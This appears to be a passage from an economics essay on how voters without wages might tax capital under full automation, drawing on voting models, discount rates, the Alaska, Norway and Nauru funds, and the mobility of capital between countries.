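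When σ is 0.5, output takes twice as long to grow by any given factor as it does in the logarithmic case, where σ is 1. If $100 becomes $200 in a year, a hundredfold rise in output takes about 14 years instead of about 7. If $100 becomes $120, it takes 65 years instead of 33. Voters therefore slow growth considerably in proportional terms, but the delay in years is small when technology is very productive, and growth of 39 or 210 percent is still explosive.

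A meta-analysis that *GATE* cites puts the average American estimate of σ at about 0.59. At that value, if $100 becomes $200 in a year, the formula gives a tax of about 26 percent and growth of about 47 percent. But the meta-analysis also found that σ was about 0.13 higher for each doubling of a country's income per person. If that pattern continued as a country grew, σ would reach 1 after about three doublings, and fast growth would no longer justify higher taxes. This is a long extrapolation from differences between today's countries.

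The formula also applies roughly to an economy with human owners. In the two-group economy that grows by 19 percent a year without taxes, voters with a σ of 0.5 and a discount rate of 5 percent would take 24 percent of capital a year, or 60 percent of the net return. Growth would fall to 7 percent, and a hundredfold rise would take 66 years instead of 24. If the same voters could tax consumption at any rate, they would want growth of about 17.5 percent, because they would control nearly all consumption and have little reason to discourage investment.

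### How far ahead voters look

Estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary widely. *GATE* uses 3 to 7 percent a year, similar to the rates governments in developed countries tend to use. *Individual Discount Rates*, by Havranek, Matoušek and Irsova, combines the results of laboratory and field experiments and finds an average of 33 percent a year after correcting for publication bias. In the earlier example, voters with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 33 percent would cut growth from 38 to 5 percent.

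Voters probably wouldn't be that impatient about national policy. Someone who is short of cash, or who expects to be much richer soon, may prefer $100 today to $130 next year without valuing next year's welfare much less than this year's. But people who have just lost their wages would also be short of cash, so for a few years they could vote about as impatiently as people choose in the experiments. If growth is accelerating, a diversion delays it most in those years.

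Concern for children and grandchildren could matter as much as patience. Suppose a voter discounts at 2 percent a year for impatience alone and doesn't care what happens after her death. If she expects to live another 20 years and faces the same risk of dying each year, that risk adds 5 percentage points, so she discounts at 7 percent. If she expects to live only ten more years, she discounts at 12 percent, close to the level at which voters would slow growth. If she cared about her descendants as much as about herself, she would discount at 2 percent. An ageing electorate could therefore vote for higher taxes on capital, unless medical progress gave older people many more years to enjoy the growth.

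Alesina and Rodrik point out that politics may leave future generations unrepresented. Meltzer and Richard suggest a related reason for public debt. If later generations will be richer, today's deciding voter has as much reason to tax them, through public debt, as to tax today's rich. The temptation to borrow would be very strong in a fast-growing automated economy, because even poor descendants could be much richer than their grandparents if transfers kept pace with output. But the borrowed money would still come out of today's investment.

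Most of these calculations assume that people always want more, but with a σ of 0.5 they already come fairly close to having enough. A person whose consumption has risen tenfold has gained 90 percent of the benefit that any increase could bring. The last tenth isn't worth waiting long for, which is another way to see why such voters take so much early.

If people want nothing beyond some level of consumption, the demand for transfers eventually shrinks relative to output. Suppose voters would be satisfied with total consumption equal to twice the economy's initial output. Once output has grown twentyfold, 10 percent of it is enough, and after another tenfold rise, 1 percent is enough. Voters could therefore press for large transfers at first and later let nearly all output go to investment. This would work only if people judged their income by what it buys, because voters who compared themselves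 with machine owners might never feel that they had enough.

### If voters can seize the machines

Voters who can seize capital would gain more by doing so than by taxing it every year. Alesina and Rodrik note that a government in their model could do better by seizing the capital stock, running it and distributing the profits. They exclude this by assumption, calling it uninteresting and unrealistic. That assumption may be harder to justify in an economy where most voters own nothing and wages have disappeared.

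If the seizure came as a complete surprise, never happened again and left the machines just as productive, growth would be higher than under the tax. In the economy with a 40 percent net return, voters who discount at 5 percent would consume 5 percent of capital a year and reinvest the rest of the return, so growth would be 35 percent. Under the tax, growth is 33 percent because owners consume another 2 percent of capital.

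The danger is that owners who fear losing their capital will reinvest less before anything is taken. Suppose they believe that each year there is a 10 percent chance of losing everything. They then consume as if their discount rate were 12 percent instead of 2, because the government may take whatever they save. If voters also take 5 percent of capital in tax, growth falls to 23 percent. The fear lowers growth by ten points, twice as much as the tax does, and voters receive nothing from it. These figures are illustrative and assume that owners can't move their capital abroad.

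A promise not to seize capital is hard to keep, because voters gain from breaking it at any time. With logarithmic utility, owners can predict the yearly tax without a promise, because voters who choose a rate of 5 percent this year will choose it again next year, however large the capital stock has become. When owners' σ differs from 1, the taxes they expect affect how much they save today, so voters may want to announce one rate and later set another. A constitution, independent courts or wide ownership of shares might make the promise more credible, provided voters still control the government.

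### While voters still earn some wages

Voters who earn wages have a strong reason to avoid very high taxes. In Jaimovich and Rebelo's model, growth comes from people who leave ordinary jobs to invent new products. A tax on profits first drives out the least talented inventors, who contribute little, and the best leave only when the tax becomes very high. Raising the rate from 30 to 60 percent lowers growth from 2 percent a year to 1.65, and raising it from 60 to 79 percent lowers growth by the same amount again.

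The deciding voter in the model is a worker who owns no patents. A higher tax brings her a larger transfer, but her wage grows only as fast as innovation. She chooses a tax of 35 percent, at which the economy grows by 1.95 percent a year, compared with 2.25 percent with no tax.

If the same voter received the transfer but no wage, Jaimovich and Rebelo's equations imply that she would choose a tax rate of about 84 percent, and growth would fall to about 1.2 percent. This calculation, which isn't in their paper, suggests that the voter chooses a moderate rate mainly because she earns a wage. That wage makes up most of her income in the model, and it is the first income she would lose under full automation.

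Strulik (2004), in *A Distributional Theory of Government Growth*, finds a similar pattern in an economy where capital has diminishing returns. While capital is scarce, even poor workers vote for low taxes, because new machines raise their wages quickly. As capital becomes plentiful, they gain less from each addition and vote for larger transfers. Strulik's formula implies that in the long run a voter with average earnings prefers a tax of about 29 percent of all income. A voter with no wage prefers 74 percent, of which about 9 points pay for productive public services.

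Even the voter without a wage chooses a rate well below 100 percent in both models, because a 100 percent tax would soon leave little to tax. The chosen rates are still much higher than the 12.5 percent of net capital income that patient voters would take in the economy growing by 38 percent. Returns are lower in these slow-growing economies, so voters gain less by waiting. If the net return were 8 percent, a tax of 5 percent of capital would also take more than 60 percent of net capital income.

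A period of partial automation could lead workers to vote for lower taxes on capital. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, model an American economy in which workers form the majority and can vote themselves a basic income. In the long run, workers tax capital more heavily than labour. While automation is under way, they accept lower capital taxes and smaller transfers so that owners build machines faster, which raises later wages and transfers. Compared with keeping taxes fixed, this policy raises workers' welfare by the equivalent of 0.7 percent more consumption and owners' welfare by 21.6 percent. Workers might well doubt that the policy is fair, even though they gain from it.

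Atolia and colleagues also recount Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley's finding that the best long-run tax on capital is zero, even for a government that cares only about workers. Later economists showed that this result depends on the owners' σ and fails when utility is logarithmic. Under full automation, a permanent zero tax on capital would leave people who have neither wages nor capital with nothing, unless the government taxed consumption or had already built up a fund.

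Voters who fear for their wages could also try to slow automation itself. Jacobs and Zamparelli find in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* that when wealth is more concentrated than labour, a democratic majority chooses less automation than would maximise output. Such a policy could delay full automation rather than slow growth afterwards.

Jaimovich and Rebelo use their model to explain why economists struggle to find an effect of taxes on growth. If voters avoid tax rates that do serious harm, the historical record contains few examples of such rates. Their own finding of no significant link is somewhat uncertain. One set of regressions compares average growth in 17 rich countries between 1981 and 2010, and another follows countries over five-year periods. In the five-year comparison, higher capital taxes go with slower growth, and the result is borderline even with controls, because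 the estimate (−0.06) is about twice its standard error (0.03).

They also address the possibility that slow growth causes tax changes rather than results from them. One test uses each country's earlier public debt to predict its tax rate, because governments often raise taxes to service debt. Another looks at tax increases and cuts separately, because governments rarely raise taxes to slow a fast-growing economy. Neither finds a significant effect. But both use 70 or fewer observations, and the first is so imprecise that it would miss a large effect in either direction.

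## What governments have done with growing and unearned income

Voters may not want the taxes that models predict they would choose, and governments don't always enact the taxes voters do want. Two kinds of experience help in judging how far the demands of people without capital would become policy. Rich democracies have had more than a century to decide what to do with growing incomes. A few governments already pay for part of their spending with the returns of an investment fund, and a whole population might live on such returns under full automation.

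### A century of social spending

Public social spending covers pensions, health care, unemployment benefits and help for the poor. The economic historian Peter Lindert found in *Growing Public* (2004) that this spending was less than 1 percent of output in most of today's rich countries around 1900, and about 10 percent in 1960. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts the average among its members today at a little over 20 percent.

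Output per person in these countries has grown roughly sevenfold since 1900. If voters had only wanted payments that kept up with prices, a programme that cost 1 percent of output in 1900 would now cost about a seventh of 1 percent. Instead, social spending per person has risen well over a hundredfold. In the long run, voters have behaved more as if they wanted a share of output than a fixed standard of living, and they have kept raising that share.

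The trend may not continue under full automation. Much of the increase pays for longer retirements and costlier medicine, and workers finance most of it through taxes on their own wages and spending, so it is closer to insurance than to a transfer from owners. The average share has also risen little since about 2010, even though populations kept aging.

The share also rose slowly, by about ten percentage points in the roughly 65 years since 1960. If growth compounds continuously at 30 percent a year, output rises a hundredfold in about 15 years. At the historical pace, social spending would gain only two or three points in that time. People who had just lost their wages would surely press harder for social spending than the voters of 1960 did. But if legislation takes years, much of the growth could happen before new programmes begin. Payments that the law already ties to output would rise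 without a new vote.

### Inequality, democracy and redistribution

In the median-voter models, a wider gap between average and median income leads to higher taxes. Roberto Perotti tested this in *Growth, Income Distribution, and Democracy* (1996) with data on up to 67 countries. He confirmed that more equal countries grew faster, but taxes didn't seem to be the reason. Inequality had little detectable effect on tax rates or social spending, and countries that redistributed more tended to grow faster.

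Branko Milanovic used better data in a study published in 2000, comparing incomes before and after taxes and transfers in 79 household surveys from 24 democracies. Governments redistributed more to the poor where market incomes were more unequal. The middle class, whose votes are supposed to be decisive, also seemed to gain more in unequal countries, but this pattern disappeared once he left out pensions.

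In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson tested the theory another way, using data from 1960 to 2010 to follow countries as they became democracies. In their preferred estimate, democracy eventually raises tax revenue as a share of output by about 16 percent, for example from 20 percent to about 23 percent. They found no robust effect on inequality. One explanation they give is that elites can capture a democracy, and another is that the middle class can direct spending to itself.

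War may have done more than the expansion of the vote to raise taxes on the rich. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016) and found that top tax rates rose most steeply when countries raised mass armies for the world wars. In their account, voters thought it fair to tax the rich heavily while the state was conscripting young men. That argument would no longer apply if robots replaced soldiers, although voters might see a different reason to tax the rich if everyone lost their wages.

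These studies make it doubtful that extreme inequality automatically produces extreme taxes. They are weaker evidence about an economy without wages. Nearly all voters in the countries studied worked or lived with someone who did, and models also predict fairly moderate taxes for such voters. None of the countries had incomes as unequal as wealth is now.

Opinion polls suggest that demand for a basic income is broad but not overwhelming. In late 2025 and early 2026, 48 percent of Americans told Karger and colleagues that they supported one. Gallup and Northeastern University found the same level of support in 2018, when they asked about a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. The wording differed, so the match may be partly coincidence, but there is little sign that years of rapid progress in AI have changed many minds. About 80 percent of the 2018 supporters wanted the companies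 that gain from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, while fewer than half were willing to pay more themselves.

### How a fund's payout rule works

A public fund grows at its rate of return minus the share it pays out each year, plus any new deposits. Suppose a fund of $100 billion earns 3 percent a year after inflation. If it pays out 3 percent, it keeps its value forever and pays $3 billion a year. If it pays out 4 percent, recipients get a third more at first, but the fund shrinks by 1 percent a year. After about 29 years the payments are smaller than they would have been at 3 percent, and after 69 years half the fund is gone.

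For voters who live on capital, the payout rate has the same effect as a yearly tax on the capital stock. With logarithmic utility, they would choose a rate equal to their discount rate. Payout rules therefore roughly indicate how patiently real governments act when choosing between spending wealth now and letting it grow.

### Alaska

Alaskans voted in 1976 to save part of their oil income. The state constitution puts at least a quarter of mineral royalties into the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund. Politicians can invest the principal but spend only the earnings, from which the state has paid every eligible resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982. Supporters hoped the dividend would give people a reason to protect the fund (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*).

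For decades a formula set the dividend at roughly half of the fund's average net income over five years. Then oil prices fell and the state ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut an expected dividend of about $2,052 to $1,022, according to *How does the PFD belong to you?*, Alaskan politician McCabe's defence of the old system. The state's supreme court ruled that residents had no constitutional right to the money and that the legislature must approve it each year.

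In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings to pay for government as well, and limited the total yearly draw to 5.25 percent of the fund's average value, falling to 5 percent from July 2021. The average covers the first five of the previous six fiscal years, which smooths out swings in the market. For the year that began in July 2026 the average was $79.9 billion, so the draw is $4.0 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. But the fund had grown to $91.9 billion by then, so the state is taking only about 4.3 percent of its value at that point. Legislators knew the effective rate would be lower than the limit when they passed the law, and minutes of the Alaska Legislature (2018) put it at 4.35 percent for the first year.

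The draw now supplies more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue, and so far the fund has kept growing. The fund started fiscal year 2026 with about $85.1 billion. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026), it then earned $10.1 billion, received $0.5 billion in royalties and paid out $3.8 billion, which left it 8 percent larger before inflation.

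From its creation through December 2025, the fund earned $114.5 billion and paid out $51.4 billion, or 45 percent. The state used $27.6 billion of the rest to protect the principal against inflation. Subtracting that sum leaves the fund's real earnings, of which Alaska has paid out about 59 percent and kept 41 percent.

The 2018 law limited the draw but didn't change the old dividend formula (Bailey, 2018, *Legislature passes Permanent Fund bill*), so politicians have argued every year since about how much of the draw should go to residents in cash and how much to schools and other services. Walker and several legislative leaders who had backed using the earnings for the budget were out of office after the 2018 election, and the winners promised to restore the old formula. Yet the 2025 dividend was $1,000, compared with about $3,800 under that formula.

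Alaska had the same dispute again in 2026. News From The States' *Alaska House passes draft operating budget* (2026) reports that Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a $3,800 dividend and a $1.8 billion withdrawal from state savings. According to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026), the budget that reached the state House floor included a dividend of about that size, on condition that a supermajority agreed to take nearly $1.5 billion from a reserve account separate from the Permanent Fund. Three Republicans from the minority joined the majority to remove the larger dividend, and the House then passed a $1,500 dividend by 21 votes to 19. Residents received $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

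Most of this dispute has little to do with how much the state reinvests, because a dollar of the draw leaves the fund whether it goes to a family or a school, and either use is mostly consumption. The proposed withdrawal from the reserve account, however, would have reduced savings to fund a larger dividend. Paying some 600,000 recipients $3,800 instead of $1,500 would have required about $1.4 billion more, nearly the whole withdrawal, and legislators refused.

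Alaska also fits the median-voter theory poorly. Everyone gets the same dividend, so cutting it by $2,800 takes as much from a poor resident as from a rich one. A voter with a below-average income should prefer to keep the full dividend and fund services with an income tax. But Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has not brought it back.

In its review of the 2018 bill, the Alaska Department of Law (2018) advised that the limit on the draw would guide later legislatures but couldn't bind them, because the constitution leaves the spending of earnings to a yearly vote. Legislators have still taken the limit seriously. The $3.8 billion they drew in fiscal year 2026 is exactly 5 percent of the average.

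They have been less careful to protect the fund against inflation. In 2025 and 2026 they approved no transfer from spendable earnings to the protected principal. The transfer skipped in 2026 was about $1.5 billion, which is still in the fund but can now be spent by a simple majority vote. The principal holds about four fifths of the fund's value. The trustees want to merge the two accounts and extend constitutional protection to 95 percent of the fund, so that politicians could spend only the yearly draw.

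### Norway

Norway puts all of the state's net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, and only parliament can take money out. Since 2001 the government has followed a spending rule, described in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. Over time, withdrawals should match the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund keeps its real value for future generations. Withdrawals may be higher in a recession and should be lower in good years.

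The rule contains no fixed percentage, so the spending limit depends on the fund's expected return. The government put that return at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule*, an article from the Norwegian business school NHH, describes how an expert commission had recommended spending only 3 percent for the coming years so that withdrawals would rise more gradually. Norwegian politicians lowered the limit voluntarily. At the fund's projected value of NOK 20,500 billion at the start of 2026, the change reduces the amount they may spend by NOK 205 billion a year, or about 4.5 percent of the output of Norway's mainland economy, which excludes oil.

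Actual withdrawals have stayed below even the lower figure. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* explains that spending about 2.7 percent of the fund in normal times leaves room to spend more in recessions, so that withdrawals average 3 percent over time. The Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* puts withdrawals at 2.6 percent of the fund in 2025 and 2.7 percent in 2026. For 2027 the government proposed NOK 608.4 billion, again 2.7 percent, according to *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

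In November 2026 other parties bargained for more. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists what they won, including cheaper bus and train passes, dental care for people over 75, more kindergarten staff and a lower tax on diesel. The deal increased spending from the fund by NOK 7.4 billion, or about 1 percent, which raised the share of the fund that Norway will spend by roughly 0.03 percentage points.

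Spending can grow quickly even when a government withdraws a steady percentage of its fund. Between 2024 and 2026, Norway's withdrawals rose from NOK 410 billion to NOK 579 billion, and from 10.2 to 12.6 percent of mainland output, although they barely changed as a share of the fund. Part of the money went to Ukraine, but the increase was possible mainly because the fund had outgrown the economy, reaching about 490 percent of mainland output in 2024, by the IMF's estimate. Norwegians now receive public spending from their fund worth somewhat more than the 10 percent of output that people would receive under the larger AI proposals.

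The table compares the two funds. The figures for oil money divide the mineral income going into each fund by the money taken out, to show how far each government still depends on new deposits.

| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fund | $91.9 billion | about NOK 20,500 billion |
| Rule | At most 5 percent of a five-year average | Expected real return, now 3 percent |
| Recent payout, share of the fund | 4.3 to 4.5 percent | 2.6 to 2.7 percent |
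| Role in the budget | Over 66 percent of general fund revenue | About 27 percent of spending |
| New oil money per dollar or krone paid out | 0.14 | 1.15 |

Alaska already relies on its fund's returns, while Norway's 2026 budget plans still have it paying more into its fund than it withdraws. Norway's spending restraint has not yet been tested by a long period without new oil money.

### The same rules in a fast-growing economy

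At present the two rules work in much the same way. Alaska's trustees aim to earn 5 percent a year more than inflation, so a 5 percent draw also spends roughly the return they expect. The rules would diverge if machines yielded much more. Suppose a public fund owned all the capital in an automated economy with a net return of 40 percent. Norway's rule, now considered prudent, would pay out the whole 40 percent, and the capital stock would never grow.

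If Alaska paid out 5 percent of its fund's current value, the fund would still grow 35 percent a year. But the state's limit is 5 percent of an average of older values, which would be far smaller in a fast-growing fund, so the payout would be about 2 percent of current value and growth would be about 38 percent. These calculations are illustrative and don't come from a published study. Nobody designed either rule for such returns, and Norwegians would probably rewrite theirs, as they revised the estimate behind it in 2017. A government that wants its people to share in explosive growth would do better to fix the share of capital it pays out than to promise them the whole return.

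With logarithmic utility, payouts of 2.6 to 4.5 percent correspond to discount rates of about the same size. Voters that patient would only trim growth. They would have to discount the future at nearly 13 percent a year to slow it, and at the 33 percent found in experiments, they would have emptied both funds long ago. But this comparison is biased, because the funds large enough to study today are the ones that governments didn't spend.

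### Nauru and the competition for windfalls

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, spent the fund it had built from phosphate mining. Soon after independence in 1968, it took over the mining of its phosphate, which farmers abroad used as fertiliser. For a time its people were among the richest in the world. They paid no income tax, and the government put part of the royalties into a trust for when the phosphate ran out.

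Nauru's trust held well over A$1 billion around 1990 but little more than a tenth of that by 2002, a loss of roughly 17 percent a year even after counting what the remaining assets earned. Governments had borrowed against the trust to cover their deficits, kept an airline running at a loss and made poor investments, including a short-lived London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. In 2004 creditors took control of the trust's best-known property, an office tower in Melbourne. Nauru set up a new trust in 2015, and this time foreign donors help to govern it.

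Competition between powerful groups may have been part of the problem, along with impatience. *The Voracity Effect* (1999), by the economists Aaron Tornell and Philip Lane, describes how several such groups can ruin a common source of wealth even if each of them cares about the future. Each group can take money from the common stock and keep it somewhere safe, where it earns less, and each knows that the others will take whatever it leaves behind.

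Suppose three groups share a stock of machines, and any money they take out earns 10 percent a year elsewhere. A group gains from leaving money in only if the machines' return, minus what the other two groups take, is at least 10 percent. In a simple version of the model, the groups raise their takings until that difference is exactly 10 percent. If machines yield 20 percent, each group takes 5 percent of the stock a year, and the stock still grows by 5 percent. If machines yield 30 percent, each group takes 10 percent and the stock stops growing. At 40 percent, each group takes 15 percent and the stock shrinks by 5 percent a year. Better technology reduces growth in this model because the groups' combined takings rise by more than the return does.

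A single group would have no reason to hurry because it would have no rivals. With a hundred small groups, the stock would grow by almost 10 percent a year when machines yield 40 percent, since each group could take only a little. The danger is greatest when there are a few strong groups and no institution can restrain them. Tornell and Lane had in mind countries such as Nigeria and Venezuela, where public spending rose sharply after the oil price increases of the 1970s.

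This possibility is more worrying than a patient majority voting for a 5 percent tax. More productive machines don't change the tax people want in the voting model with logarithmic utility, but they raise it in Tornell and Lane's model. Which model better fits an automated country would depend on whether its budget process can make claimants settle for shares of a fixed total, as Norway's does. Alaska's limit on the draw has also done this so far, though with heated disputes.

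### How far the comparison with oil holds

Oil runs out, and investing in wells doesn't create more of it, so a government that wants a lasting income has to turn it into other assets. Under full automation, machines can build more machines, so overspending gives up far more future income than it does with oil. An Alaskan who gives up $100 of today's dividend can hope for about $5 a year after inflation. In an economy where machines earn 40 percent, the same sacrifice would bring $40 a year. Voters would have a much stronger reason to wait, though people reluctant to shift consumption over time might respond to being so much richer by consuming more right away.

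Norway and Alaska also invest their savings mostly outside their borders, so their withdrawals don't visibly reduce the world's stock of capital or the growth of their own economies. But if the whole world paid its people out of capital income, the payments would reduce investment somewhere.

The largest difference is that Norwegians and Alaskans still work. Norway expects unemployment of 2.1 percent in 2027 and wages that rise faster than prices, and taxes from the mainland economy bring in more than three times as much as the fund. People with a pay cheque can wait for a fund to grow. In Bohrer's report, some Alaskans put the dividend into college savings, while others needed it for heating oil and winter tires. If everyone needed the money for essentials, legislators would be under much more pressure.

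The fund is now too small to withstand that pressure. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 740,000 Alaskans would cost $8.9 billion, almost 10 percent of the fund's value. Over the past decade the fund has earned about 8 percent a year before inflation, so it would shrink even if the state government took nothing for itself.

The record of these two governments gives some support to the idea that democracies can leave capital to grow, but saving was fairly easy in both places. Norway also had stable democratic institutions long before it found oil. In states without such institutions, income that doesn't come from citizens' work may weaken citizens' control over their rulers. Governments that can do without taxes have less need for consent, and they can buy support or pay for police. Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001),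 that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, some back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

### Political power without labour

All the voting models assume that people still control the government after machines have replaced them at work. But some historians of democracy argue that industrialisation spread political rights because it gave power to large numbers of workers who could organise and strike. If that is why elites accepted democracy, they might stop accepting it once they no longer need workers.

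Trammell and Patel think democracy can survive this change. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that AI may spread destructive abilities widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They don't want people to threaten each other with plagues, but they hope a society could, with some imagination, arrange for everyone to keep enough real power to demand a say in its laws. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and which people now have to maintain on purpose.

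As long as democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. Many voters also regard inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair than inequality from work, so they might equalise capital income without wanting to weaken personal rights in general.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states have served people partly because they depended on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence fades. People can then lose influence without anyone planning a coup, and each loss makes further losses easier. For instance, companies that profit from AI can spend their money on lobbying, and a state that lives on taxes from AI has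 less reason to listen to its citizens.

A co-author of that paper responded to the more hopeful case in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. The co-author argues that engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that data centres in orbit would be safer still. If ordinary people could blackmail the state in this way, the state would have a strong reason to control them more tightly, and it could use predictive policing to find dissent before it became a revolt. The co-author also questions whether people would go on owning most capital, since AI systems would understand new kinds of assets better than human investors do.

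The reply is persuasive about destructive power, but that power is a poor basis for pensions. It is less persuasive about elections. Retired people can't strike, yet pensions are among the largest items in public budgets because pensioners vote. But pensioners are safer than a whole population without work would be, because they live among workers who also expect to retire, and the police and soldiers who would have to enforce a cut are human beings with parents.

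The order of events could therefore matter, because when wages first begin to fall, people will still have votes, and officials and soldiers will still be human. People could use that time to write their claims into law, and Alaska's experience suggests that the kind of law matters. The constitutional protection of the fund's principal has lasted half a century. The dividend formula was set only by ordinary statute, and politicians abandoned it in the first serious budget crisis after oil prices fell. Even constitutional protection works only while there are courts able to enforce it and people who obey them.

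If Kulveit and colleagues are right, voters won't slow explosive growth, because they won't be able to divert much output to themselves. The split between consumption and investment would then depend on what the machines' owners want, or on what the machines do if nobody effectively owns them.

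## What happens when capital can move to another country

A government can tax only the machines, owners and purchases within its reach. If one country taxes machines heavily, owners can build their next ones in another country, which then gets the growth instead.

The effect on world investment depends on how much of the investment a country loses turns into consumption and how much moves abroad. Suppose a government collects an extra $100 million from machine owners and pays it to people who spend it on food and travel. The owners respond by building a $1 billion data centre abroad instead of at home. Investment in the taxing country falls by as much as $1.1 billion, but world investment falls by $100 million at most. The examples here are illustrative and don't come from published studies.

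### Why capital would become more mobile

People care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments tax income from capital at lower rates than wages. They expect full automation to make capital even more mobile.

Owners usually move capital abroad by letting a factory wear out and building the next one in another country, rather than by shipping the factory itself. Capital therefore moves faster when new investment is large compared with the existing stock. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. If the investor reinvests all earnings, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital as the high-tax country after around a decade at a 5 percent annual return, or in less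 than a year at a 100 percent return.

Capital leaves a high-tax country faster when machines wear out, because investors can choose not to replace them. In the AK economy that grows by 25 percent a year, where 5 percent of machines wear out annually, an investor who stopped replacing machines in the high-tax country would after two years have about two and a half times as much capital in the other country as in the high-tax one.

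Today's factories need workers, often with scarce skills, so they are tied to particular places. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, including places where few people live. Trammell and Patel point out that American companies already build data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. They add that new technology may let machines operate in international waters and in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

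The effect of fast growth follows from simple arithmetic and would apply in any economy that grows explosively. The idea that capital could escape to sea or space is more speculative, since machines there would still need energy, spare parts and protection.

### Two countries that consume different shares

Suppose two countries start with equal output and the same technology as the AK economy above. The saving country invests 60 percent of its output and grows by 25 percent a year. The spending country diverts 10 percent of output to transfers and grows by 20 percent. At first, no capital crosses the border. The table gives each country's output as a multiple of its starting level.

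| Year | Saving country | Spending country | Ratio | World growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 22.5% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 23.0% |
| 20 | 87 | 38 | 2.3 | 23.5% |
| 50 | 70,000 | 9,100 | 7.7 | 24.4% |

World growth rises towards 25 percent because the saving country makes up a growing share of the world economy. After twenty years, world output is about a year and a half behind where it would be if both countries saved. The delay can never exceed about three years, the time the saving country takes to double its output. If both countries spent as much as the spending country does, the world would be almost four years behind after twenty years, and the delay would keep growing.

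The drift is slow, however, if most of the world diverts output. If the saving country began with a tenth of world output, it would need more than fifty years to catch up with the rest, and the world could fall about ten years behind. A small low-tax country therefore can't do much for world growth unless it attracts capital from elsewhere.

When capital is mobile, the spending country's share of the world's machines can fall quickly. Suppose the country pays for its transfers by taxing machines on its territory, and owners respond by putting every new machine in the saving country. The spending country's stock then shrinks by 5 percent a year. After ten years it has about 60 percent of its original machines but only about 3 percent of the world's, and its tax revenue has shrunk too. World growth stays close to 25 percent. In this extreme case, voters in the spending country have hardly slowed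 the world economy, and they haven't got the transfers they wanted.

### How rivalry could restrain transfers

Large countries can discipline tax havens today because havens have small economies. Trammell and Patel give the example of Switzerland, which gave up its banking secrecy after a 2010 American law set a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that didn't report their American account holders. Once capital alone drives growth, the country that attracts the most capital might soon have a larger economy than the rest of the world combined, and could then threaten any country that tried to punish it.

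Voters could accept smaller transfers if they feared a country that saves more. In the two-country example, suppose the saving country spends 3 percent of its output on its armed forces. After twenty years, the spending country would need nearly 7 percent of its own output to match that budget.

The gap would widen much faster if growth accelerated. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, suppose one country invests half its output and the other invests 40 percent. If each country's technology depended only on its own machines, the country that invested half would have about twice the other's output after 20 years and about 34 times as much after 40. If ideas crossed borders freely, the gap would be far smaller, but rivals may well guard their best technology.

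Rivalry could also slow growth, because armies use up output too. If the spending country took the extra 4 percent of output from investment to keep up, its growth would fall by another two percentage points. Rivalry favours growth only to the extent that governments cut transfers by more than they add to military spending. An alliance might let a slower-growing country keep generous transfers without having to match its rival on its own.

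### What simulations of mobile capital find

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models 17 regions that together produce 98 percent of world output. People in the model work, save, raise children and retire, and companies choose between older technology and newer, more automated technology. In the main scenario, which stops well short of full automation, AI makes automation ten times faster, and capital's share of American income rises from about 34 to 60 percent by 2060.

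In this model, US output is more than 70 percent higher by 2050 than it would have been without the new technology, but world output hardly changes. Regions with expensive labour and cheap capital adopt the technology immediately, and investors move money there from other regions. China, where labour is cheaper, doesn't adopt it until 2046. People also save less because they expect to be richer later. A boom in one country therefore comes partly at the expense of others, even if taxes don't change.

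Benzell and Ye then simulated giving Americans a permanent basic income of $5,000 a year at 2022 prices, on top of existing benefits. If $12,000 for each adult costs 11 percent of output, $5,000 costs a little under 5 percent. They tried funding it by raising all personal taxes, by raising income tax on top earners, and by introducing a value-added tax. In each case, output in 2050 was about 2 to 3 percent lower than without the basic income. The lowest-earning 76 percent of Americans were better off and everyone else was worse off.

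A basic income funded by a tax on companies did much worse in Benzell and Ye's model. When the United States alone raised the tax, businesses left, the tax base shrank and every group ended up worse off, including the people the payment was meant to help. They publish no figures for this case, and the result depends on their assumption that capital-intensive businesses can move freely between countries. That assumption is probably too strong for today's economy, but it would become more realistic as machines replaced local workers.

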